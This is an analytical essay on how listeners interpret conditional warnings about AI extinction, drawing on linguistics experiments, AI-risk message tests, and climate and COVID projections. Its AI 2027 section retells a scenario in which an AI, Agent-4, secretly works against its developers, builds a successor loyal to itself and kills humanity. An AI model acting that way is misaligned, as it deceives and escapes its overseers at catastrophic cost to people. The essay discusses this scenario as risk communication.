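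"If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" doesn't imply that you won't get the money unless you mow, and von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, doubts that listeners usually draw that conclusion. Someone who wants the money but hates mowing can still ask whether cleaning the garage would do. He imagines a wealthy aunt who offers a C-average student five dollars for getting a B on the next history test. Nobody thinks the student would lose the money by getting an A. Von Fintel argues that listeners infer only that the money depends on what the student does, because another C would earn nothing.

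Applied to AI, von Fintel's weaker inference is that the speaker doesn't think everyone will die whatever happens. This is consistent with the view of the biologist who fears an AI-designed pathogen. It is also more encouraging than an unconditional forecast, because it suggests that the speaker sees at least one way to avoid that outcome.

In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips tested how often people take "if A, then B" to imply "if not A, then not B." Each experiment had about 32 students, who read that John had taken a test and that Mary had said, "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test." In some trials, the students had to assume that John had not understood the chapter and say whether Mary's statement then implied that he had not done well. In the first experiment, they said it did about half the time.

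Cariani and Rips expected the rate to rise if somebody first asked Mary for all the ways John could have done well. It didn't rise reliably, even when students also read that Mary knew all the ways and was willing to share them. It rose clearly only when Mary said this was "the ONLY way" or that she was listing "ALL of them". Without such a phrase, students thought in only 14.5% of trials that she had mentioned all the ways.

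Other experiments that Cariani and Rips review suggest that people accept the inference more readily for promises and threats, which only work if the reward or punishment depends on what the listener does. People also accept it more readily when they can't think of another cause. For example, "If the butter is heated, then it melts" sounds like "The butter melts only if it is heated", because hardly anything else melts butter.

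Yudkowsky and Soares's title doesn't contain the word "only". A listener who has never thought about AI and pathogens may infer it anyway, for the same reason as in the butter example, but the biologist won't. If ordinary listeners behave like Cariani and Rips's students, which is a large assumption, as many as half could conclude that a ban on superintelligence would remove the whole danger. In the notation used earlier, they would be setting P(D|not B) to zero, although the title doesn't give that probability. A speaker who wants to avoid this can add "and that isn't the only way AI could kill us".

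### What "if" suggests about the speaker's own forecast

Listeners also use the word "if" to guess what the speaker expects. Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2022), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, give the example of an epidemiologist who says that if the pandemic is over next year, the conference will be held in person again. Most people would infer that she doesn't know whether the pandemic will be over. If she had known, she would have said so, because that would have been more informative.

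Grusdt and colleagues turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. A speaker makes a flat statement only if she thinks its probability is above some threshold, and says "if A, then C" only if P(C|A) is above the same threshold. Among the sentences she could honestly say, she tends to choose the most informative. Flat statements rank highest, followed by conditionals and then statements with "likely". The listener infers from the sentence what beliefs would have led her to choose it.

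Suppose the threshold is 90% and she says, "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." The listener can infer that she thinks superintelligence is at least 90% likely to kill everyone if it is built, and that she probably thinks it is less than 90% likely to be built, or she would have said that someone will build it. But he can't infer that she is hopeful. If she thinks it is 85% likely to be built and 95% likely to kill everyone if it is, she puts the overall chance that it kills everyone at about 81%, and under the model she would still say "if". A listener who took the book's title as a sign that its authors expect to survive would have been wrong, since both told WIRED that they expect superhuman AI to kill them.

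The model assumes that a speaker only wants to inform people. A campaigner may instead say "if" because she wants listeners to prevent A. Her "if" then shows little about how likely she thinks A is.

Hearing a conditional can also change the listener's belief in A. Collins and colleagues ran ten experiments in which people rated probabilities from 0 to 10, with or without first hearing somebody assert a conditional. In one scenario, set at a liberal arts college, Sue says that if Lisa is majoring in astrophysics, she's working late in the library. When the "if" part was unlikely, as astrophysics is at such a college, hearing the conditional raised people's estimates that it was true. When the "if" part was already likely, as with an arts subject, hearing the conditional from four people lowered the estimate, and hearing it from one person made no reliable difference.

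Hearing "if A, then C" also made people think C was more likely if it had seemed unlikely before. This makes sense, because people seldom warn others about things that can't happen.

A conditional warning about AI can therefore raise a listener's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, even if the speaker never mentions that overall chance. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will be built and a 20% chance that everyone dies if it is. Leaving out other dangers, the overall chance is 1%. If the warning raises those numbers to 10% and 40%, the overall chance becomes 4%. The speaker's expertise probably affects mainly the listener's estimate of the chance that everyone dies if the AI is built. Collins and colleagues attributed a conditional sentence about malaria patients to either a medical student or a professor of medicine. People raised their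 estimate of the probability of the "then" part given the "if" part more when the speaker was the professor, but their estimate of the probability of the "if" part didn't reliably change for either speaker.

A warning may lose its second half as people repeat it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) suggests that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can become "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Its main example is Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The argument is based on an interpretation of how people talk about AI, not on measurements of the effects of such messages.

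### Warnings, threats, promises and predictions

"If" sentences have several uses, often with the same grammar. Suppose a father and daughter are standing beside a frozen lake.

- "If you go out on the ice, you'll fall through" is a warning. The outcome is bad, and he doesn't control it.
- "If you go out on the ice, I'll take away your skates" is a threat. The outcome is bad, and he would bring it about himself.
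- "If you stay off the ice, I'll buy you hot chocolate" is a promise of something good that he controls.
- "If it thaws tonight, the ice will be gone by Sunday" is a prediction. He isn't trying to change what she does.

Psychologists group warnings with tips as advice, and threats with promises as inducements. Wood, Haigh and Stewart (2016) note that people can promise or warn without saying "I promise" or "I warn you". Readers tell the two groups apart quickly. When Haigh, Wood and colleagues (2011) measured reading times, people slowed down almost at once if a text confused a promise with a tip. They slowed down later if it confused a promise with a threat, since both are inducements.

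A true warning can still fail to persuade. Psychologists have found that how true people think a conditional promise, threat, tip or warning is tracks P(C|A), the chance of the outcome if the listener takes the action. How well they expect it to change behaviour varies instead with P(C|not A), the chance of the outcome if the listener doesn't. The warning "If you smoke, you'll get a cough" is true but useless to a smoker who works in a coal mine and expects to cough anyway.

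Suppose two voters both think superintelligence would be 90% likely to kill everyone if built. One thinks the chance that everyone dies is 1% if nobody builds it. The other puts that chance at 85%, because he expects weaker AI to kill everyone anyway. Both should call the conditional warning true, but only the first has much reason to support a ban on superintelligence. The warning leaves out the probability they disagree about, P(D|not B).

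A voter can't decide whether anyone on Earth builds a superintelligence, whereas a daughter warned about thin ice can decide whether to step on it. The voter can write to her representative or join a campaign, but she may think the chance of disaster is almost the same either way. The warning gives governments and companies a reason to act, but it gives her one only if she believes that people like her can influence them.

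### A warning that sounded like a threat

The day after Coxon resigned, Cal Newport responded to posts by Coxon's former colleagues. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and a post by another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Newport summarizes the posts as an announcement that the company is building what its staff believe is a weapon of mass destruction, probably can't avoid deploying it by accident, and has no interest in stopping.

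Taken literally, "threatened" is wrong. To threaten is to say you will deliberately cause harm, usually to back a demand. Neither man makes a demand in his post or wants the outcome, and Newport concedes that the harm would be unintended when he uses the word "accidentally". He also writes that the companies "explicitly describe" their tools as weapons, but neither post he quotes does so, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best.

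But the posts aren't ordinary warnings either, because Hubinger works for one of the companies trying to build the thing he fears, whereas the father at the lake isn't the one walking on the ice. Hubinger is more like a bus driver who tells his passengers there is a one-in-ten chance of a fatal crash and keeps driving. The passengers would tell him to stop the bus, which is roughly what Newport tells Anthropic. Newport's anger makes sense as a reply to someone admitting to a danger he is helping to create.

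Whether the comparison is fair depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If other companies would soon build the same thing with less care, as many people at Anthropic may believe, its staff are more like one driver in a convoy of runaway buses, and their warning is naturally meant for whoever can stop all the buses. If stopping would greatly reduce the risk, Newport is right about nearly everything except the word "threat". Hubinger and Marks don't say which they believe in the posts he quotes.

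Newport also adds his own condition to Hubinger's forecast. He guesses that Hubinger means a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision for days at a time, and he says the obvious solution is to stop making those agents more powerful. He doubts that they can become superintelligent on their own. Hubinger's later post about superintelligence suggests that Newport guessed wrong, although Newport's version, unlike the original, makes clear what readers are supposed to oppose.

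Commenters on Newport's post reacted to the same message in varied ways. One was "appalled, but feeling powerless", and asked how individuals could mobilise. Another had been betting on extinction for a year and advised people to work out their personal response to it. A third suspected the companies of stirring up fear to win regulations that would keep out smaller rivals, and a fourth asked, "can't we just unplug it?" Many experts share the last reader's intuition. In Field's survey, 41% of the AI experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

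Forlini describes a similar reaction from a friend who reports on arts and culture and asked for her thoughts "on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The friend had heard an unconditional forecast, since she called the apocalypse "impending", but she still assumed that something could be done. Forlini complains that Coxon gave people like her friend no answer, and she expects his posts to produce more anxiety than change.

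### What experiments on AI messages have found

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about the harms AI already causes. This is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present problems, though such talk may still affect which problems governments and funders attend to.

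Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works, and their views shifted substantially. In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles, some with phrases that treat AI as a person ("how they think") and some without, and the phrasing made little or no difference.

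So what an article claimed mattered much more than small changes in its wording. If that holds generally, changing "will" to "would" in a warning may have little effect, but adding or removing a condition might have more, because it changes the claim itself. The Doomsday packet can't settle this because the excerpt that Hou and colleagues print mixes a cautious forecast, that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", with a call for immediate measures.

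The Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, comes closer to testing a conditional warning. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, a physics lecturer put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The share who *strongly* agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

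Because the question included the word "unimpeded", the rise is in something like the audience's estimate of the chance of disaster if nobody intervenes. The organisers didn't ask for the overall chance as well, so nobody knows whether the audience left thinking that disaster was more likely or only that it would be likely without intervention. There was also no comparison group, people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, and Soares is a co-author of the paper.

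The warnings that worry people most don't always win the most support for action. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk from AI did most to raise people's sense of danger. Hopeful messages did most to raise support for regulation, partly because they persuaded readers that regulation could work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. This is the best evidence here about people's sense of agency, and it suggests that a warning can win more support for regulation by pointing to a way to avoid the danger, as a conditional warning does at least by implication.

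Telling people that the danger is close may alarm them less than campaigners hope. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told three groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth no date, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The people given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones. Losing a job is a much more familiar prospect than extinction, so the result may not apply to warnings about extinction.

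Extinction also does badly as a campaign theme. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, it came last in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026, where participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked for both conservative and liberal men and women began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covered OpenAI's escaped model and the Hugging Face break-in before turning to future catastrophes.

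These tests took place before Coxon's posts, which Axios says drew more than 110 million views within days. The view count doesn't refute the test results, since people can see a post without changing their minds. Axios also reports that Americans had been growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

There is less evidence about young people. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Harvard students aren't typical of people their age, and the question didn't measure whether they felt hopeful or hopeless. The Harvard event's results included only four undergraduates among 89 people.

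Research on climate messages addresses some of what these studies leave out. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. The study didn't test fatalistic wording, so it doesn't show how people respond to being told that a disaster is coming and nothing will stop it.

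### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies compares a conditional warning about AI with a flat forecast, and no published experiment seems to have done so. It would not be hard. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same short article, by the same speaker and with the same evidence, and change only the central claim:

- "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die."
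- "AI will kill everyone."
- "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, and I think someone probably will."

Another group would read an article about AI that doesn't mention catastrophe. All participants would then estimate four probabilities, first as they think the speaker would and then for themselves: the chance that someone builds advanced AI, the chance that everyone dies if it is built, the chance that everyone dies from AI if nobody builds it, and the overall chance that everyone dies from AI. The answers would show how many people read "if" as "and", how many infer that a ban would make us safe, and what "if" leads them to believe about the speaker's forecast. A good check would be to ask whether the diplomat from the start of the discussion, who accepts all the arguments but expects a successful ban, disagrees with the speaker.

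Participants would also report how worried they are, whether they think people can still prevent the disaster, and whether they support a pause or a ban. People often say they support things they won't act on, so the researchers should offer them a real action, such as sending a message to their representative, and repeat all the questions a month later. A separate sample of teenagers and students would provide the missing evidence about young people.

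If half of one group supported a ban and 55% of another did, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 97 people in each, the size of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday group, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

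## How climate and epidemic scientists handle projections that depend on choices

Climate scientists faced the same problem decades before AI researchers did. How warm the Earth will be in 2100 depends on how much coal, oil and gas people burn, which nobody knows in advance. So they estimate warming under several assumed emissions paths, and they have agreed on terms meant to keep people from mistaking the results for forecasts.

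### Projections and predictions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research. In its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* it describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Each one describes a way the future might go.

A climate projection is a climate model's output for one of these scenarios. *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, repeats the IPCC's definition, under which a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". A prediction, by contrast, claims that something will happen. A satnav that shows an arrival time for each of three routes is giving projections, because it doesn't predict which route the driver will take. According to the World Bank glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when somebody calls it "most likely".

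In the terms used for AI, a projection is like a conditional warning and a prediction is like a flat forecast.

### From a story about coal to a range of temperatures

The best-known scenario, RCP8.5, dates from 2011. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, tell its history for the climate news site Carbon Brief. It leads to a temperature in five steps:

1. Modellers imagined a world with no climate policy, high population growth and about five times as much coal use by 2100.
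2. A model of the economy, energy and land use turned that story into emissions for each year.
3. Models of oceans, soils and forests gave the amount of gas that would stay in the air.
4. From that amount, physicists calculated the extra heat the gas would trap. By 2100 it reaches 8.5 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which gave the scenario its name.
5. Climate models turned the extra heat into warming.

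The last step can be done roughly by hand. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, so 8.5 watts equals slightly more than two doublings. Schneider's 2003 testimony to the US Senate, *The Case for Climate Change Action*, gave the usual range for the warming from one doubling as 1.5 to 4.5°C. The middle value, 3°C, gives a total of 8.5 / 4 × 3, or about 6.4°C. The temperature would take centuries to settle at that level because oceans warm slowly. For the years 2081 to 2100, the IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

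The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. The range covers uncertainty about how the climate responds, but not about whether people will burn that much coal. In the notation used for AI, the IPCC estimated something like P(D|B) and did not estimate P(B).

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios assigned no probabilities to its 40 scenarios, which caused a dispute. Using these scenarios, the panel's next assessment could project only that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, and readers could not tell whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one.

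Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in Nature in 2001 that people would assign their own probabilities to emissions scenarios published without them. As the IPCC (2007) summarized his argument, users would pick a scenario arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Within months, two climatologists treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely and got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming.

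Counting scenarios is a poor way to estimate the probability of high emissions. The newest set has two high-emissions scenarios, two medium and three low. Weighting them equally gives high emissions a 2 in 7 chance, or 29%. If the designers had added another high scenario to study a question about ice sheets, that figure would have risen to 3 in 8, or 38%, even though high emissions would be no more likely.

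Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in the same journal two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They argued that natural scientists get probabilities by repeating a measurement many times, whereas emissions depend on what people will choose to do, and the 21st century will happen only once. The IPCC's lead authors had unanimously taken a similar view. They thought that no method of putting probabilities on a 100-year forecast was widely enough accepted to pass review.

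The point about repetition rules out probabilities based on counting, but not degrees of belief. The point about choice is stronger. A government deciding whether to close its coal plants has no use for the probability that it will, just as a company deciding whether to build superintelligence has no use for P(B). But most people who use the scenarios don't control the choices behind them. An engineer in Rotterdam choosing the height of a sea wall can't set the world's emissions, and if nobody tells her how likely high emissions are, she has to guess. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) raises the same problem for investors, who can't price an asset without judging how likely each scenario is.

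Schneider's testimony shows what the engineer is missing. He combined two scenarios, one with heavy fossil-fuel use and one with rapid progress in clean technology, with low, middle and high values for the warming per doubling of CO2. With heavy fossil-fuel use, both the middle and high values took the world past 3.5°C, the level he counted as dangerous, before 2100. The high value did so even with clean technology.

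Suppose the chance of passing 3.5°C is 60% with heavy fossil-fuel use and 20% with clean technology, which are round numbers that fit Schneider's curves. Someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely gets an overall chance of 40%. Someone who gives heavy fossil-fuel use only a 10% chance gets 24%. Schneider admitted that his six curves couldn't yield an overall probability. He expected estimates that combined both kinds of uncertainty to be "the wave of the future", but to stay controversial because they would rest on so many assumptions.

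The designers of the newest set of scenarios still decline to assign them probabilities. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, say that doing so would require subjective judgments "that are not widely shared across the community", and leave the question to later research. They do make some judgments about likelihood, without putting numbers on them. They require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that it has more than a negligible chance of happening, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

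### "Business as usual"

Not all climate scientists used these terms as the IPCC defines them, with "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones. *“Prediction” or “Projection”?* (Bray and von Storch, 2009) reports a survey in which about 29% of climate scientists associated "projection" with probable developments, and about 20% associated "prediction" with merely possible ones.

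RCP8.5 lost its condition in a similar way. Its designers had placed it at roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy, and Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of this work, told Carbon Brief that it had "never been a likely outcome". Yet some researchers called it "business as usual" in their papers, which changed the condition from "if the world burns five times as much coal" to "if we carry on". Most readers assume that we will carry on, so they may take the scenario as a forecast. The phrase "on the current trajectory" carries the same risk in warnings about AI.

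The mistake was easier to make in 2011 than later. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Emissions growth then flattened. By 2017 two researchers were calling the projected fivefold rise in coal use exceptionally unlikely. In *Emissions*, published in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome", arguing that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

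The climatologist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), which answered the claim that carrying on as usual would probably mean about 3°C of warming, not the 3 to 5°C usually quoted. A serious argument for the high scenarios is that warming itself makes the land and oceans release carbon dioxide and methane. If that effect is strong, the world could become very hot even with moderate human emissions. As with AI and the engineered pathogen, there may be a second way to reach the same outcome.

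In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues abandoned the successor to RCP8.5, which reached the same 8.5 watts per square metre. They judged such high emissions implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions trends. Their new High scenario is "as high as plausible". They say that reaching it would require rolling back climate policies, and that it is not business as usual. They don't call their Medium scenario the most likely one, although it extends the policies of 2025.

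Under the High scenario, the estimated warming in 2100 is about 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* likewise says that warming could still exceed 4°C. The scenario also depends on an assumption about climate damage. To avoid counting that damage twice, the designers assumed that climate change does not harm farming or economic growth, so warming does not slow the economy that produces it.

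### The scenario in American politics

Opponents of climate policy used the researchers' criticism of RCP8.5 for their own purposes. In May 2025 a White House executive order on "gold-standard science" cited federal agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misleading the public. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. In February 2026 the administration revoked the Environmental Protection Agency's endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health.

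On 16 May 2026, after the new set of scenarios came out, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, which doesn't write the scenarios and had made no such admission. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, pointed out in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that researchers write a new set of scenarios for every round of modelling, and called this one "totally normal". Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, added that the revision partly reflects the world's progress away from fossil fuels.

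The president's mistake was also one of logic. A projection is wrong only if the assumed emissions wouldn't have caused the projected warming, so evidence that those emissions won't happen doesn't refute it.

In August the administration proposed removing most references to the highest scenarios from the latest National Climate Assessment, which underlies much of the government's planning. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, called this a serious mistake. On 2 December, FactCheck.org's *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* (Yandell, 2026) reported that Trump had again gone too far by falsely claiming, after failed climate talks, that a UN group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science.

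Scientists and journalists gave their critics some grounds for complaint. In September Zeke Hausfather, who had criticized the "business as usual" label in 2020, co-wrote a New York Times article that called the new projections "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) correctly objected that the climate community had issued no forecasts. He worried that people would misuse the new High scenario as they had misused RCP8.5.

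Briggs (2014) raises a harder objection in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*. He argues that a bad forecast shows that the model behind it is flawed, even if the forecast is later called a projection. The objection would succeed if nobody could check a projection whose condition never came true. But climate scientists can put the actual emissions into the old model and compare the result with the measured temperature. Hausfather and three colleagues did something close to this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences.

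### The Imperial College report

Epidemiologists had a similar dispute in 2020. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a report on the new coronavirus in Great Britain and the United States. The team calculated that if nobody took control measures or changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus. Slightly under 1% of those infected would die, about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

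The team called this condition unlikely in the same sentence. They also estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people apart from others would roughly halve the deaths. Stricter measures for the whole population could reduce deaths much further, but would have to continue, on and off, until there was a vaccine. The figures most people remembered were the 510,000 and the 2.2 million.

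A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with these measures, British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. His earlier figure of half a million assumed no such measures, but some commentators announced that he had cut his prediction, and people still accuse Imperial of having made a wildly wrong one. The 20,000 estimate did prove too low. The government imposed the measures, but deaths in British hospitals alone passed 20,000 a month later. Two years on, after several lockdowns and a vaccination campaign, the British total was above 160,000.

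Better-informed critics attacked the conditional claim itself by pointing to Sweden, which kept most shops, restaurants and primary schools open. At the rate Imperial calculated for Great Britain, a country of Sweden's size would have lost about 80,000 people, while Sweden lost fewer than 15,000 in the first year. But Sweden, like Britain, didn't meet the condition. Its government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and sent older pupils home to study, and many Swedes avoided other people without being ordered to.

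Probably no country could have met that condition, because people stay at home when their neighbours are dying, so the projection of 510,000 deaths is almost impossible to test directly. Scientists could still check its assumptions. A large antibody survey of England in the summer of 2020, also run from Imperial, put the death rate among infected people at about 0.9%, the figure Ferguson's team had assumed.

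The report's wording can't have helped. The team wrote that "in an unmitigated epidemic, we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", where a climate scientist following the IPCC's rules would have written "project" instead of "predict".

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might compare its title to the projection of 510,000 deaths. Both state what will follow from a course of action that their authors hope people will avoid, and a critic who complains that the disaster hasn't happened has ignored the condition. The comparison is right about that but weaker in other ways.

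Climate and epidemic scientists have better evidence for their conditional projections than anyone has for what would happen if superintelligence were built. Climate models have passed tests. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, several groups forecast that its dust and sulphur would cool the planet by a few tenths of a degree, and Schneider could tell the Senate that it had done so. Epidemiologists had data from earlier epidemics and from China. Nobody has any record of how superintelligences behave, so estimates of what they would do vary much more. For a given course of emissions, the top of the IPCC's likely range is less than twice the bottom. The estimates quoted earlier of the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence run from 2.9%, in the sceptical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, to Yudkowsky and Soares's own near-certainty.

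Climate scientists can tell people a good deal without predicting which scenario will happen, and most of the remaining uncertainty about 2100 depends on what governments and voters choose. With advanced AI, what would happen if someone built it is at least as disputed as whether anyone will. A speaker who says only "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is giving one end of a very wide range of views about the outcome.

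Warming builds up gradually with each year's emissions, and 3.3°C of warming does much the same kinds of harm as 4.3°C, but less of it. Researchers can compare each year's emissions with the scenarios and replace the set every several years. The newest set includes a High-to-Low scenario, in which the world follows the High path until the middle of the century and then cuts emissions to net zero by 2100. The delay does a lot of damage, but people are still alive to change course, as they would not be after human extinction.

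On MIRI's view, there can be no High-to-Low scenario for superintelligence, because everyone would be dead before they could learn from the mistake. If Barnett and colleagues are right that AI will gain power gradually, AI is much more like the climate, and a new set of scenarios every few years would work well enough. The epidemic lies in between, because deaths lag infections by weeks and a government that acts late can still save most people. The climate could also change abruptly, and van Vuuren and colleagues keep a High scenario partly to study tipping points.

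Billions of people and nearly 200 governments determine the world's emissions. No single decision matters much, so the total changes slowly enough that researchers could rule out some of the old scenarios by looking at a decade of trends. Past trends are a worse guide to whether anyone will build superintelligence soon, because a few companies and governments will decide that and one meeting could change the outcome. However, the people making that decision are few enough to warn in person.

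Warming also differs from AI risk because it depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. If five countries with equal coal emissions promise to stop burning coal and one breaks its promise, the world still avoids four-fifths of those emissions. Yudkowsky and Soares say "if *anyone* builds it", so on their view a single builder of superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. If five companies could each build it, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one builds it.

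**One scenario or several.** Publishing several scenarios makes the condition harder to overlook, because a reader who sees seven temperatures for 2100 knows they can't all be forecasts. People can still pick out the worst number, as they did with RCP8.5, which was one of four pathways, and Imperial's 510,000, which appeared alongside much lower figures. But anyone who wanted to correct them could point to the other scenarios in the same document. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives one condition and one outcome. Its readers have to work out what the authors would expect if governments banned the work, or if companies waited 30 years.

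### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the nearest thing AI has to a scenario set. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and Scott Alexander helped to write it. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival catches up. In October 2027, a leaked memo shows that OpenBrain's researchers suspect its latest system, Agent-4, of working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings at that point.

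- In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons.
- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read. The company then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. People survive and grow rich, though the committee holds an alarming amount of power.

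The two endings resemble the High and High-to-Low scenarios, which also share a path until a decision separates them. The endings make the condition unusually vivid because the reader sees a particular group of people choose. They also show that the authors don't think the outcome is settled.

In other respects *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. Its authors said they first wrote the race ending, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely have kept humans in control from the same starting point. By the World Bank's rule, a projection that its authors think most plausible is a prediction. The title also suggests a forecast because it names a year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the key breakthroughs, though Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that they would come later. In late 2025 he wrote that progress was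 somewhat behind the story and that his own estimate was now around 2030. Newspapers then reported that he had pushed back his date for the possible destruction of humanity, much as Trump would later say that the IPCC had admitted a mistake.

AI 2027 also includes the outcomes in its story. In climate research, the scenario stops at the emissions, and separate models produce a range of temperatures with a stated probability, so a reader can accept the emissions and question the models. The AI Futures Project did publish separate forecasts of computing power and of how fast AI would improve, but it had no tested model of what goals Agent-4 would have. The race ending therefore gives one result instead of a range, with no estimate of how often the same decision by the committee would end well, or how often slowing down would end in disaster anyway. With two endings, readers may also do what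 Schneider feared and assume that each has a 50% chance.

The largest gap is that OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in both endings. The committee's vote changes how the company builds it, which affects the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds it, but the chance of building it is effectively 100% in both. Neither ending includes the successful ban that the diplomat expects or the treaty that people at MIRI are campaigning for. A comparable set of climate scenarios would all assume that the world burns all its coal, and would differ only in how well people cope with the heat. To cover the whole argument, the AI scenarios would need at least one more ending, in which governments stop the work in 2027 and keep it stopped, and an estimate for each ending of how likely everyone is to die.

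## Forecasts of doom that change what people do

People can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it, which may make it true or false. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The accuracy of an unconditional forecast that AI will kill everyone depends partly on whether companies and governments let anyone build superintelligence, and some of the people who will make that decision will read the forecast.

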